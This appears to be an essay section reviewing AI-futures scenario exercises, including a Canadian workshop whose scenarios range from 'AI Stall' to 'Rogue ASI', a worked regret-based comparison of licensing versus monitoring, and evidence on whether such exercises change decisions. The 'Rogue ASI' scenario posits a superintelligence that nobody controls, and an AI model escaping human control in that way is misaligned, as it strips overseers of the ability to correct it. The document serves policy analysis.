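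The organisers used three dimensions: how capable AI would be by 2030 (five conditions), whether people could control it (two), and how many developers would be at the frontier (three). They chose five scenarios in advance from the 30 possible configurations.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Can people control it? | Who has it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026 | Yes | Many companies in many countries |
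| Precarious Precipice | Close to AGI | Mostly | Many companies and states |
| Hypercompetition | Superintelligence | Yes | Two or more companies or states |
| Hyperpower | Superintelligence | Yes | One company or state |
| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence | No | Nobody controls it |

The researchers looked for extreme and neglected risks rather than likely futures. They included controllable superintelligence, although they consider it highly unlikely in such a short time, because some companies and politicians are counting on it. They left out AGI as a separate stage because they expected it to lead to superintelligence almost immediately. That assumption excludes futures in which human-level AI exists for years before superintelligence, which would give governments much more time to act.

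Participants discussed the risks in each scenario and recommended policies. They considered separate company and state versions of *Hypercompetition*, and American and Chinese versions of *Hyperpower*. People who discussed *AI Stall* concluded that wider use of existing AI would transform national security even without better technology. In discussing *Precarious Precipice*, participants worried that people would forget how to do work that machines had taken over. At the end, many supported international monitoring of AI capabilities, a system for reporting incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and archives that would survive a digital collapse.

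The two versions of *Hyperpower* are nearly a controlled comparison, since they differ mainly in which country has the only superintelligence. Participants found possible benefits in the American version, although they saw nuclear war as its main risk. They found none in the Chinese version, which some called "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Their reasons included China's authoritarian government and Canada's alliance with the United States. But the participants were mostly Canadian officials and experts, who would probably have preferred an American monopoly before the workshop, so their answers are better evidence of their loyalties than of the difference in danger.

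The report's main conclusion is that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. The discussions can't establish this, because the organisers had already put superintelligence into three of the five scenarios and had given participants a background paper on the scenarios and their implications. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also argue, independently of the discussions, that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would be too dangerous to ignore. This is a good argument for making plans, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on them.

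### Comparing plans by regret

Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide their recommendations into "no regrets" actions, which should help in most or all scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. They advise starting both at once because AI could advance suddenly, although a government would normally start with the "no regrets" actions.

An action can help in several scenarios and still cause regret, because another action might have helped more or cost less. The "no regrets" list includes encouraging widespread use of reliable AI. In *Precarious Precipice*, however, one danger is that people hand too many decisions to AI, and the report suggests that governments may have to limit its use.

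Regret also has a precise meaning, with which a government can compare plans without knowing how likely each future is. The regret of a plan in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss that any available plan would have had there. The planner finds the largest regret of each plan and chooses the plan for which this is smallest. The British scenarios could supply the futures for such a comparison, but three invented ones are enough to show how it works. The losses are also invented:

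| Plan | Slow progress | Continued progress | Rapid progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict licensing: loss | 4 | 3 | 5 | |
| Monitoring only: loss | 1 | 4 | 9 | |
| Strict licensing: regret | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Monitoring only: regret | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Licensing scores three points worse than monitoring if progress is slow and four points better if progress is rapid. The largest regret is therefore 3 for licensing and 4 for monitoring, so licensing is the safer choice by this rule.

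Suppose the monitors could also order a dangerous system to be shut down, which lowers the loss from monitoring under rapid progress from 9 to 7. The regrets for monitoring become 0, 1 and 2. The largest is below the 3 for licensing, so the recommendation changes to monitoring. The two plans tie when the loss is 8. An adviser should give the minister this threshold along with the recommendation, because few people could say with confidence whether the loss would be 7 or 9.

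A planner who wanted only to avoid the worst loss would still choose licensing after the change, because its largest loss is 5 and monitoring's is 7. Choosing between the two rules is a value judgement about whether a government should care more about how bad things get or how much better it could have done.

The result also depends on which futures and plans are in the table. With the original losses, leaving out rapid progress would reduce the largest regrets to 3 for licensing and 1 for monitoring, so monitoring would rank first. Leaving out slow progress, as Britain's health department did in its exercise, would make licensing appear to have no regret.

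Adding a plan that nobody would choose can change how the other plans compare, which many people would find strange. Suppose we add the option of doing nothing, with losses of 0, 6 and 12. Its largest regret is 7, so it comes last. But its loss of 0 under slow progress raises the regret of licensing in that scenario from 3 to 4, and licensing now ties with monitoring.

Likelihoods matter too, if the planner has any worth using. With chances of 60% for slow, 30% for continued and 10% for rapid progress, the expected losses from the original table are:

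strict licensing = 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.8

monitoring only = 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.7

Monitoring is better on these figures. The regret rule is most useful when people disagree so much about the likelihoods that no set of estimates would be credible. When they broadly agree, the rule ignores useful information.

### Advice to companies, and what happened to decisions

Koessler and Schuett recommend that companies hoping to build AGI use scenario analysis to identify risks. Staff would describe possible futures and examine each one for dangers. They could combine this with the "fishbone" method, which starts from a harm and works back to its causes by repeatedly asking why it might occur.

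Koessler and Schuett "recommend" scenario analysis but "strongly recommend" three of the other nine techniques in their review: the Delphi method, lists that classify risks, and matrices that combine likelihood with consequence. They advise companies to use several techniques together, along with direct tests of what their models can do. They also want companies to have procedures that make sure the results affect decisions, because a company could otherwise hold an excellent workshop without changing what it releases or when.

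There is little evidence that scenario exercises have changed decisions about AI. The best-known success comes from the oil industry. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that Shell used scenarios to plan and came through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors. But Shell is a single company that may have had other advantages, and people remember the example partly because the scenarios turned out to be useful.

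AI companies commissioned or hosted four of the Intelligence Rising games. The facilitators say that playing could greatly change what people believed about AI, and that many players became more humble about their plans. They based this on conversations during and after the games, and were preparing a separate study with surveys and interviews. Even if players' beliefs changed, that doesn't show that anyone changed a release date or a budget as a result.

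The Canadian report lists dozens of recommendations but doesn't identify any decision that the government changed afterwards. Neither does the British account of the health department's exercise. Some members of an OECD expert group on AI futures asked for more scenario exercises after a year that had included several (OECD, 2024). One suggested "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve a lot and everything else stays the same, so that the effect of each change is easier to see. The requests show that members found the exercises useful for discussion.

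Scenario exercises may have changed some decisions without outsiders hearing of it. The Ottawa workshop took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, and companies rarely explain in public why they delayed a product. Officials attend many meetings and read many reports, so even they may not know which one changed their minds.

A department could test at little cost whether a scenario exercise changes its plans. Before the exercise, officials would write down what they planned to do, how much they would spend and what would make them change course. They would do the same a month later and explain any differences. If several teams were due to take part, the organisers could choose at random which ones went first and compare them with the teams still waiting. The test would not show whether the new plans were better.
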